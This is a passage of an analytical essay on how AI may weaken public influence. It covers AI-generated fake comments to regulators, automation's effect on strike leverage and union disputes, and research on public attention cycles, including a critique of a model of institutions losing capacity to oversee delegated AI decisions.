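The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports that the Bay Area campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. CleanTechnica (2026) reports the lawmakers' request. No one has reported that AI played a part in the other two cases. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes comments that were identical down to the line breaks. In New Mexico, residents said their names had appeared on letters supporting the data centre after canvassers approached them, according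 to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

The best-documented problem is the use of people's names without permission, which began before generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation, of which only 6% were unique. Repetition made that fraud easy to spot. AI can remove that clue by wording every comment differently, so the fakes that officials still catch may be the most crudely made.

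Some comment counts were inflated without fake letters. Until the US government removed the option on 4 September 2026, anyone who attached a file on its main comment site could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried it, and one total jumped from 310 to over a million. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the real number was about 164,000.

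In response, California Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026 to establish that an AI system does not count as a "person" in public consultations. The bill passed its final votes by 74 to 0 and 37 to 0 (LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026)) and became law on 30 September (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)), seven months after its introduction and 15 months after the air agency's vote. Such speed is unusual, but local governments wanted the law and it places little burden on AI companies. Agencies still have to do the hardest part, which is working out whether the person named on an email sent it.

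### What identity checks restore and what they cost

Written comments used to work as a costly signal, and checking who sent each one can restore part of that value. The following numbers are invented:

| Check | Real comments left | Fake comments left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Link in a confirmation email | 700 | 400 | 64% |
| Official identity document | 300 | 10 | 97% |

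With the strictest check, an official can trust nearly every comment but loses 700 real ones. People who distrust the authorities, or who comment on a phone during a break at work, are probably also more likely to give up than professional lobbyists. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, opponents of the state's bill, including the group Oakland Privacy, said it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The committee proposed an amendment to protect people's own use of AI when they take part.

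New Mexico's confirmation emails are a weak check on false comments. People whose real email address appears on a false comment can report it, but a campaign that invents both the name and the email address can confirm its own messages. Urban planners interviewed in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* suggest asking for a ZIP code or a resident's connection to the issue. Real residents can answer easily, but a program using a purchased list of addresses could do so with only slightly more difficulty.

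Officials could instead check a random sample, so most people would not be bothered. The Los Angeles agency tried something similar when it contacted about 175 senders, but only five replied, and three of them denied writing the messages. Even if those five were typical, the share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the agency had reached 100 senders by phone and 60 had denied writing, the range would have been about 50% to 70%.

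None of these checks measures how much a real sender cares, because a resident who approves an AI-written letter with one click passes every identity test. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on opinion polls and town meetings. Polls measure how common a view is without requiring effort from respondents, and meetings show who cares enough to give up an evening, but both are slower than counting emails.

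### Who gains from the same tools

Suppose a company can produce 100 good submissions to a regulator in a year and a residents' group can produce five. If AI lets each produce 50 more, the company's advantage falls from 20:1 to less than 3:1. If AI instead multiplies everyone's output by ten, the advantage stays at 20:1 and the group is 950 submissions behind instead of 95.

AI's help with writing probably benefits groups with few resources more, because a group with no lawyers gains more from a competent draft than a company with a legal department does. Its help with outreach seems to favor organizations that already have large contact lists. CiviClick's chief executive said the Los Angeles campaign contacted over half a million people from the company's own database to get its 20,000 messages, so about one person in 25 responded. A new residents' group could produce similar letters but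 wouldn't have a database like that.

Governments can demand phone records, match faces in a crowd and shut off the internet, powers that neither companies nor movements can buy. AI makes phone records and images of crowds much easier to search, which helps a government find organizers before they have many members. Officials also take some risks when they use AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) relays a warning from former American officials that courts might overturn rules the government wrote with AI. That would give opponents another reason to sue.

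Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply AI could gain even if everyone had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. This matters more to opponents of AI than to most movements, since they may be campaigning against the company that supplies their tools. Running a freely available model on their own computers would avoid this dependence and keep their plans private, but it takes technical skill that many small groups lack.

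### How to tell whether small groups benefit

Optimists can argue that a few residents with AI can now read a long permit application, find its errors and write a serious objection. American law favours this kind of work. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), whose authors both handled public comments as federal employees, explains that agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that the law gives more weight to the substance of the arguments. One good objection could therefore matter more than 20,000 emails.

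Pessimists expect movements' richer opponents to use AI on a larger scale and officials to stop trusting what the public writes to them. Stricter checks on these messages would then discourage ordinary people from writing, while professional campaigns would learn to pass the checks. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, ask whether merely knowing that AI might have written a letter changes how people think about taking part.

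If the optimists are right, groups with few members and little money should start to win binding rules more often, or sooner after they form. Local opponents of data centres won almost every vote in 2026, but their neighbours already agreed with them, and there is no evidence that they won because of AI. A fair comparison would include groups that lost and match groups by size and resources.

Researchers could offer AI tools and training to a random half of 200 local groups and count the rules each half had won after two years. The Nonviolent Action Lab planned to start evaluating AI tools for movements in late 2026. Even if the groups offered AI tools won more rules, their advantage might be temporary because their opponents had not yet adapted, so researchers would also need to track small groups' success over several years as companies and governments adopted the same tools.

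## Automation and the power to strike

AI can fake a letter to a regulator, but it can't fake a strike, because strikers have to give up their pay. Automation does weaken strikes, though, by letting an employer keep earning while its staff are on strike. Few employers are known to have used AI this way, and where they did, it seems to have done only a small part of the strikers' work. But the threat of automation may lower pay even where employers haven't automated anything, and workers who wait to bargain until AI can do their jobs will probably have much less leverage.

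### What a strike is worth

Strike leverage is the loss workers can impose on an employer by withholding their labour. Suppose a firm earns R a day before wages when everyone is working and S a day during a strike, and that strikers get u a day from other sources, such as casual work. If the two sides settle on pay of w, the firm keeps R − w instead of S, and the workers get w instead of u. With equal bargaining power, both gain the same amount from settling:

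R − w − S = w − u

Solving for w gives

w = (R − S + u) / 2

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal earnings, R | 100 | 100 |
| Earnings during a strike, S | 20 | 60 |
| Strike leverage, R − S | 80 | 40 |
| Strikers' other income, u | 10 | 10 |
| Pay, w | 45 | 25 |
| Left for the firm, R − w | 55 | 75 |

Pay falls by 20 even if the machines never run on a normal working day. If S rose to 90, pay would fall to 10, which the workers could get elsewhere, so threatening to strike would gain them nothing.

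The formula assumes that the workers bargain as one group, that both sides know all the numbers and can wait equally long, and that automation changes only S. The last assumption matters most. If the same technology also made the workers more productive and raised R to 140, their pay would stay at 45. So AI that helps people do their jobs can offset the damage to their pay from AI that could replace them.

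The model also predicts that strikes never happen, because two sides who know the numbers would settle at once. Real strikes often begin because one side has misjudged the other. Nobody knows how well an employer could get through a strike using untested software, so AI could cause more strikes for a while even as it makes them less effective.

### Research on the threat of automation

The best-known economic model of this threat is about hiring, not strikes. In *Robots or Workers?*, Leduc and Liu (2021) describe firms that can automate a vacant job if the cost is low enough. This option makes the vacancy more valuable to the firm, so it can negotiate a lower wage with an applicant. The vacancy's value plays the same role as S, and an increase in it lowers pay even if the firm never buys a robot.

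Leduc and Liu estimated their model with American data from 1985 to 2018. The ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 37 times as much as real wages did, compared with only about 9 times in the model without automation. This comparison supports the model less than it seems to, because they fitted the model to the same data. Automation also helps workers in the model, since firms advertise more jobs when they can automate the ones they fail to fill. But the threat of automation is greatest in a boom, when workers are scarce and could normally ask for the most. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) concludes that automation contributed substantially to the fall in workers' share of national income over the previous two decades.

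Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for the effect in American survey data on pay. Workers in occupations that were easier to automate earned less, and the difference was larger where unions were stronger. Workers with strong unions have more to lose because they get a larger share of the gains from settling. If the workers in the example got a quarter of those gains instead of half, automation would cut their pay from 27.5 to 17.5. They would lose 10 instead of 20, but would still earn less than workers who got half. Part of Arnoud's result could be due to companies' ability to move many of the easily automated jobs abroad.

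All these studies use data from before generative AI. No statistical study seems to have tested whether strikers win less where AI can do more of their work. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly counts agreements or describes individual disputes.

### Employers that kept operating

The clearest case of automation defeating a strike is the Wapping dispute in London. The city's newspaper printers had great leverage because a newspaper that isn't printed on time is worthless the next day. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company News International moved its four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, where journalists could type articles straight into a computer system and members of the electricians' union ran the equipment. The company dismissed about 5,500 striking workers and kept publishing. The print unions gave up after just over a year. In the model's terms, S rose from almost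 nothing to nearly R within days.

No employer is known to have done anything similar with AI. Journalists at The Guardian went on strike in December 2024 over the planned sale of its sister paper, The Observer. According to the union-side lawyers Vogt and Subasinghe, managers used AI to write headlines, and the strikers noticed because the headlines were "weird". The sale went ahead, but the headlines are unlikely to have decided the outcome. Earlier that year, the union at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette accused the paper of using AI to replace strikers' labour, People's World reported. The paper had also hired more than two dozen replacement workers, according to Common Dreams' *'AI Will Not Scab Us'*, so it relied little on AI.

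In spring 2024, while about 3,000 graduate workers at Boston University were on strike, a dean encouraged faculty to consider AI tools to make up for some of the lost teaching (Times Higher Education, *US university suggests AI could help ‘offset’ striking instructors*, 2024). Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, found no evidence that the university used AI this way. Ordinary course software probably helped the university more. The university's servers held the teaching materials, grades and attendance records, so it could lock out a striking instructor and give a replacement the whole course.

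A strike at one warehouse is much less effective if software can send the orders to another. When thousands of workers at eight American Amazon sites went on strike before Christmas 2024, the company said that packages would arrive on time because it could shift orders between sites. Employers can also use software to weaken a union before it has enough members to strike. In 2020, leaked documents showed that Amazon was ranking Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionizing, using data such as staff turnover and calls to human resources.

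Reiber and colleagues openly support unions, deliberately left out employers' statements, and include an organizer from the Boston University campaign, but they are careful in their claims about AI. They argue that most employers able to replace strikers with AI would probably have done so well before a strike. If so, counting the strikes that AI has broken will miss most of its effect on workers' power.

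American law may not stop such replacement during a strike either. Employers can permanently replace people who strike over pay with other people, but according to Gantt, a Harvard law student, it is unclear whether they can permanently automate those jobs. Gantt proposes making the employer prove it had a legitimate business reason. Most countries protect strikers better. A committee of the International Labour Organization considers replacing strikers outside essential services a serious violation of workers' rights. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that this should include replacing them with AI, though the committee has not yet considered such a case. A ban would keep S low during the strike, but an employer could still automate the strikers' jobs the year before.

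### What strikes over AI have won

| Dispute | Demand about automation | Length of strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limit AI to research and similar help | 148 days | AI can't reduce a writer's pay or credit; no one has to use it |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2024–2025 | No full or partial automation | 3 days | Ban on full automation only; job guarantees |
| Kaiser mental health staff, March 2026 | AI must not replace jobs | 1 day | No agreement at the time of the strike |
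| ProPublica, April 2026 | AI must not replace jobs; a say in its use | 1 day | No agreement at the time of the strike |
| Five McClatchy newspapers, May 2026 | Ethical rules for AI | 1 day | No agreement at the time of the strike |
| Yale clerical and technical staff, 2026 | Limits on AI job tools | None by mid-October | No agreement after 14 months of talks |

Hollywood's writers feared that tools like ChatGPT could replace them and wanted studios to use AI only for tasks such as research, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. They won much of this. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. But the agreement left open whether studios could train AI models on writers' work, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. Actors helped the writers by joining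 them on strike in July 2023. The actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

The dockworkers' union went on strike on 1 October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas. Its president wanted "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation" (Fortune (2024)). Employers ended the strike by offering a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides postponed talks on automation until January. The contract that members approved in February 2025 kept an existing ban on fully automated terminals. It let employers introduce partly automated equipment if they guaranteed work for dockworkers, so the union won much more on pay than on automation.

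The 2026 strikes were much smaller. Over 2,400 mental health workers at the hospital group Kaiser walked out across northern California, and one of them said Kaiser refused to promise in the contract that AI would not replace their jobs (Fight Back! News' *National Union of Healthcare Workers unfair labor practices strike against Kaiser*). At the investigative newsroom ProPublica, 92% of union members had voted to authorize a strike (TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*). The McClatchy journalists were also angry about pay. The company had asked newsrooms for 20% more output and offered a 2% raise (Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'*, 2026).

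A one-day strike costs each worker about 0.4% of a year's pay, while the writers' 148-day strike cost them about 40%. Because a short strike costs workers so little, it shows the employer that they are unhappy but gives little evidence of whether they would stay out for five months.

Many unions bargain over AI without striking. In a 2025 study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, 20% of European services unions reported a collective agreement that dealt with AI, and 42% were discussing or negotiating over it. These figures don't show how strong the agreements are, because a clause that only requires the employer to inform staff counts the same as one that protects their jobs.

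### Who else could have leverage

If AI can do most of a firm's work, the few people it still can't replace become more important. The dockworkers show how much such a group can win in three days. But they used their leverage for themselves, and the office staff who book the cargo got nothing. American law also restricts strikes aimed at another company. Workers can support each other more easily within one employer, as when Kaiser's nurses struck in sympathy with the mental health staff. If AI could do more of a therapist's job than a nurse's, this kind of alliance would become more valuable to therapists.

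Being hard to replace doesn't give strikers enough power if their employer keeps its income. Harvard's graduate workers struck for six weeks in spring 2026, disrupted end-of-year grading and went back without a contract, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Graduate Workers Begin Strike*. Students had presumably already paid for the term, so Harvard kept most of its income. In November, though, Harvard doubled its pay offer to a separate union of lecturers and researchers, which then called off a week-long strike (Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Academic Workers Call Off Strike*). The graduate workers were striking again at the same time, which may have added pressure. AI was not a main issue in either dispute.

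Staff at AI companies have used their leverage effectively, but not always to restrain AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Within months Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. Altman returned within five days. Those employees could have stopped the company's work by leaving, but many of them had a financial stake in its success.

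American tech workers have begun forming and joining unions, according to Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*. Their leverage may not last long, because AI companies are delegating their own research to AI faster than almost anyone else is delegating work.

Customers can reduce a company's income without a strike. Starbucks staff posted videos of strikes and firings to discourage customers from buying there, and workers at about 550 stores joined the union. They still had no first contract when Reiber and colleagues wrote their study. European shoppers had more success against genetically modified crops, but supermarkets could easily buy other ingredients. A customer who objects to AI in an insurer's claims office may not know which insurers use it, or may find that they all do.

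Workers who are easy to replace can still have influence as voters, and voters have already restricted data centres in dozens of places. Protecting jobs has been harder. In 2023 and again in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. Truck drivers were still doing nearly all the driving at the time, and they could persuade legislators but could not get a binding rule.

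These examples make it likely that some people will still have leverage as AI spreads, but often they will not be the people losing their work. Threatened workers would then need allies with a reason to take risks for them, and building such alliances takes time.

### Bargaining before AI can do the job

Workers may have the most leverage before AI can replace them, because S is still low. This is also when a promise not to replace them looks cheapest to the employer. Suppose S in the example above could rise from 20 to 60 before the next contract. A clause banning the firm from using machines to do strikers' work would then keep pay at 45 instead of 25. The clause would be worth 20 a day to the workers and would cost the firm the same amount.

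If the firm thinks the machines have a one in four chance of being ready by then, it expects the clause to cost 5 a day. If the workers think the chance is three in four, they expect the clause to be worth 15 a day. The workers could offer to take 10 a day less now in return for the clause, and both sides would expect to gain. Once everyone can see that the machines work, the clause costs the firm the full 20 a day, and the two sides can no longer both gain from the trade.

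In 1974, about 1,800 New York printers let their newspapers bring in computerized typesetting in return for jobs for life. The London printers at Wapping faced much the same technology 12 years later, but by then their employer could publish without them, and they lost their jobs. There were other differences, including new British laws that restricted picketing, so timing does not fully explain the outcomes. The New York agreement protected only existing printers. Newspapers did not have to replace those who retired, and the trade died out. West Coast dockworkers made a comparable deal in 1960, accepting machinery in return for about $29 million towards guaranteed pay and early retirement.

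Some workers are again trying to act early. Hyundai plans to use humanoid robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Its South Korean workers went on strike in July 2026 in a dispute that Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* (2026) links to robots.

Striking early is hard because workers give up pay over a harm they may not yet have seen. ProPublica has never laid anyone off. Its management said it was "too soon to know exactly how AI will affect our work" and did not want to make promises it might be unable to keep (Scott, in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*). An uncertain employer may therefore prefer not to commit itself, even if a promise seems to require little of it. The journalists struck anyway, which shows that workers don't always wait for layoffs. But the journalists also wanted higher pay and stayed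 out for only a day.

The harm can be hard to see even after it begins. At Yale University, the union for nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers says AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs, which it calls "passive automation" (Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). This resembles Leduc and Liu's model, in which firms automate jobs that are already vacant. Nobody loses a job on a particular day, so there is no obvious moment to strike. But each unfilled post leaves the union with fewer people who can strike and gives the university more practice at running with fewer staff.

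Yale's staff disagree about how well the AI software works, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). A library assistant said that it competes directly with her work, while an assistant in the physics department said that it wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work. If the physics assistant's experience is typical, the union still has most of its leverage. The unions have warned Yale to prepare for a strike, which would be their first since 2003. The clerical workers' contract is due for renewal in January 2027.

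## Public attention and the political agenda

Jobs that employers quietly leave unfilled are hard to strike over and hard to keep in the news. The lack of steady coverage slows reform, because legislatures deal with only a few big issues at a time and tend to pick ones the public is watching. A slow harm can go unaddressed for years. But once the public pays attention, legislatures can pass a law within months if someone has already written it.

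Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain the bottleneck using the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between parallel and serial processing. Governments handle thousands of issues in parallel by leaving each to a small community of specialists, who mostly make minor adjustments. Large changes usually need the president or Congress as a whole, and both take up issues one or a few at a time.

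If a legislature could pass five major laws a year and 100 problems each needed one, the average wait would be about ten years. But real legislatures don't take problems in order, so how long each one waits depends heavily on how much attention it gets.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that domestic problems typically go through an "issue-attention cycle", suddenly becoming prominent and then fading while still largely unresolved. The cycle has five stages. At first, few people besides the problem's victims pay attention to it. Then some event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, they learn what fixing it would cost. Interest then declines as people get discouraged or bored and a newer issue draws their attention. In the last stage, the problem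 stays in the background and occasionally returns to the news.

Downs thought three conditions made an issue likely to go through this cycle, according to a student guide by Simonpoli (2023). Most people suffer much less from the problem than a minority does, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. Gradual disempowerment meets the last two conditions well, since delegation to AI saves firms money and makes dull news. It meets the first only early on, while the losses fall mainly on groups such as young people looking for entry-level work. If most people came to feel the loss, Downs's theory implies that attention would last, but by then they might have much less power to act. A slow harm may also stay in the first stage of the cycle for a long time, because no single event alarms anyone.

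Downs also wrote that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort afterwards than problems the public has not yet discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as founding, replacing or abolishing an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, two-thirds of the changes in environmental policy came in the 1970s, and none before the 1960s. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

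The 66% is a rough figure. The "1930s" in these data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which makes later activity look greater. The five areas also leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no busier afterwards. But welfare and defence stayed well above their earlier levels, so Downs seems to have been right about at least some areas. One likely reason is that a new agency still has staff, a budget and people who depend on it after the public loses interest. A burst of attention to AI could therefore have a lasting effect if it produced an agency to monitor delegation, even if the agency's first rules were weak.

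### Long stillness and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones studied several decades of American policy and found that it typically changes little for years and then changes abruptly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet periods, one set of interests often controls an issue, helped by a favourable public image. Nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and expertise. When opponents got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, new groups and officials became involved, and the established interests' control began to collapse.

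Baumgartner and colleagues also use the term "negative feedback", but they mean pressure that keeps policy stable, so in their theory it works against reform. Positive feedback takes over when attention from one group attracts attention from others. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, concern and hearings then stopped moving together. It isn't possible to say which of the three started the process.

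This theory gives more reason for hope about slow harms than Downs's does, because it doesn't require a dramatic event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile that grows grain by grain until it suddenly slides. The theory still predicts a long wait followed by a possible sudden change, and it doesn't predict when that change will come. Getting onto the agenda doesn't guarantee reform either, since opponents often weaken proposals at the decision stage.

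A harm that grows faster should cause alarm sooner, but the response may still come too late. Suppose legislators act when a harm reaches eight times its present level and then need two years to get a rule into force.

| Doubling time of the harm | Legislators act | Rule in force | Size of the harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | after 6 years | after 8 years | 16 times today's |
| 4 months | after 1 year | after 3 years | 512 times today's |

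In the second case the rule comes five years sooner, but by then there is 32 times as much harm, if the harm can grow that far.

Attention also affects some parts of government more easily than others. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that institutional friction (the resistance to change from rules and procedures) increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This may partly explain why many AI debates have produced hearings and bills, but far fewer have produced national laws.

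### Topics that rise and fall faster

If the public loses interest sooner than it used to, movements have less time to turn alarm into law. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues looked for such a change in seven datasets, using only the most popular items in each (*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, 2019).

| Source | Period | What they counted | Did popularity rise and fall faster over time? |
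|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2013–2016 | Uses of the top hashtags | Yes |
| Google Books | 100 years | Uses of common phrases | Yes |
| Hollywood films | 40 years | Ticket sales per cinema | Yes |
| Google searches | 2010–2018 | Searches for top terms | Yes |
| Reddit | 2010–2015 | Comments on the most discussed posts | Yes |
| Scientific papers | 25 years | Citations | Hardly |
| Wikipedia | 2012–2017 | Visits to top articles | Hardly |

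Hashtags that reached Twitter's global top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a fall of about a third. Their peaks in use were about as high as before, but they were shorter and came more often.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model in which people copy a popular topic until they are bored with it. For a single topic, the model reduces to

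L′ = p L (1 − q Y)

Here L is how much new content on the topic appears at a given moment, L′ is how fast that amount is changing, and Y is all the content so far. The rates p and q describe how fast people produce and consume content. L stops growing when Y reaches 1/q. Solving the equation gives a peak of p/(2q) and a total of 2/q, and the topic stays above half its peak for a time of about 3.5/p. If both rates double, the peak stays the same, but the topic lasts half as long and gets half as much total content. The full model adds competition between topics and lets people forget old content. The researchers could reproduce all the main patterns in the Twitter data by changing one rate. The fit is good for such a simple model, but it doesn't prove that faster communication caused the change.

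The findings also provide little direct evidence about politics. A hashtag can leave the top 50 while people keep discussing the issue under another name, and a difference of a few hours on Twitter matters little to a bill that takes a year to pass. The acceleration on Twitter was weaker among less popular hashtags, which probably include many that small campaigns use.

These data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they can't show how AI-generated content has affected attention. AI can write far more articles, but people have no more time to read them, so in the single-topic formula p might rise without q. Peaks would then become higher and shorter, while the total for each topic stayed the same. Asking a chatbot about a planned law might make someone more likely to contact a legislator, but people who get answers from a chatbot instead of a newspaper might never hear about the law.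 This evidence doesn't show whether AI has changed how closely people follow the news or how much they take part in politics. A direct test would give a random half of a large group access to a chatbot and track what both halves read and did over several months.

### The policy-myopia model

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that short attention could weaken human control over AI as well as delay reform. In the paper's scenario, set around 2049, AI systems choose what people see by how much attention it attracts, so urgent and upsetting events crowd out slow risks. Institutions move money and analysts to each new emergency. Staff who could have foreseen slower problems leave, and officials hand more decisions to AI because people seem slow and expensive. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions,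 while the AI systems keep pursuing the values their designers gave them decades earlier.

The central equation tracks C, the capacity of human institutions to question and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 D − 0.09 u)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and u is 1 in years when institutions leave their own capacity unused and 0 in other years. If they delegate every decision and never use their own capacity, it falls by 17% a year. It halves in less than four years, and 3.5% is left after 18 years.

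Capacity can't grow in this equation. At best, with no delegation and regular use, it stays the same. The model therefore builds in the irreversible decline that it is supposed to explain. Sahoo reports that capacity reaches a point of no return in slow, medium and fast scenarios, after 8 to 50 years, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But any positive rates of loss would produce a decline, so the test could hardly have failed. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

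Some of the support for the chosen rates is also weak. Sahoo claims that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, but the 2009 paper cited for this, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", is about short-term memory.

Sahoo's historical validation uses a single series of US budget figures. Sahoo sorted spending into "prevention" and "crisis" and found that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That can't be right, because $150 billion is 86% of only about $175 billion, and the US government spends trillions. The percentages are probably shares of the two categories combined.

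Even if the dollar figures are correct, they show only that one category of spending shrank. They don't measure attention, delegation or AI, and they don't show why the spending fell. Congress capped much of its annual spending in 2011 to reduce the deficit, which could account for part of the fall. A smaller budget also doesn't necessarily mean an agency has lost its expertise. Peters and Hogwood's data show the opposite pattern in several policy areas, where government stayed more active after attention had peaked.

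The basic worry is still reasonable, since an office that spends every month on emergencies has little time for anything else. One of Sahoo's remedies, which doesn't depend on the equation, is to give institutions that work on slow problems a budget that only a supermajority could change, so that emergencies couldn't use it up. Sahoo accepts that the money would sometimes be needed elsewhere during a crisis.

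### When a short burst is enough

Shorter and more frequent bursts of attention can help a movement that has a proposal ready. Suppose public attention to an issue used to last twelve weeks once a year and now lasts six weeks twice a year. Campaigners who need eight weeks to draft and pass a bill could have succeeded before but would now run out of time. Campaigners with a finished bill that needs only four weeks to pass would have two chances a year instead of one. Kefauver, for example, already had a finished drug bill.

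Protective movements may well have only weeks to act after an accident. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (2026) followed online news for up to 30 days after such events and found that coverage surged rapidly, then declined gradually.

AI has repeatedly returned to the news since 2023, through a Hollywood strike, fights over data centres, a mass robotaxi failure and developers' decisions to pause training. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that several earlier studies found a sharp rise in coverage of AI. If each new incident occurs before people have forgotten the last, general concern about AI could keep building, and legislators would have repeated occasions to act.

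But these incidents concern different problems. A story about a data centre's water use keeps AI in the news, but readers don't learn from it how many decisions a hospital has delegated to AI, and it may displace a story that covers this. How journalists assign blame also affects what people ask for. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of reporting on a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, distinguishes coverage that blames particular officials or agencies from coverage that blames the wider system. If this distinction also applies to AI coverage, reports that blame one careless company would probably lead people to demand that the company be fined, rather than that delegation be limited everywhere.

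### How to tell whether attention to AI lasts

The crime example suggests tracking three things each month: news articles, the share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem, and legislative hearings. Polls that ask only whether people are worried would miss much of this, since in New York just 2% of voters put AI data centres first.

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) identifies bursts of attention by counting monthly articles and Google searches on nine topics. It defines a peak as one month or a few consecutive months well above the underlying trend. For AI, the quiet months between peaks would be more informative than the peaks. If coverage rose from 1,000 articles a month before an incident to 5,000 during it, then fell to 1,500 six months later, attention would have faded but settled 50% above its earlier level, as Downs expected. If the count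 fell back to 1,000 after every incident, the repeated news would not be producing a lasting increase in attention.

The trend also needs to be taken into account, because a steady rise in coverage increases the level that counts as a peak. Google's search figures can mislead because they are relative to the busiest month, so one enormous month makes all the others look small.

Most importantly, researchers would have to count articles and hearings about delegation separately from those about data centres, chatbots for children and new products. They could sort articles by whether they report people losing a say in decisions, and hearings by whether a witness proposed a rule about it. Total coverage of AI could double while both counts stayed near zero.
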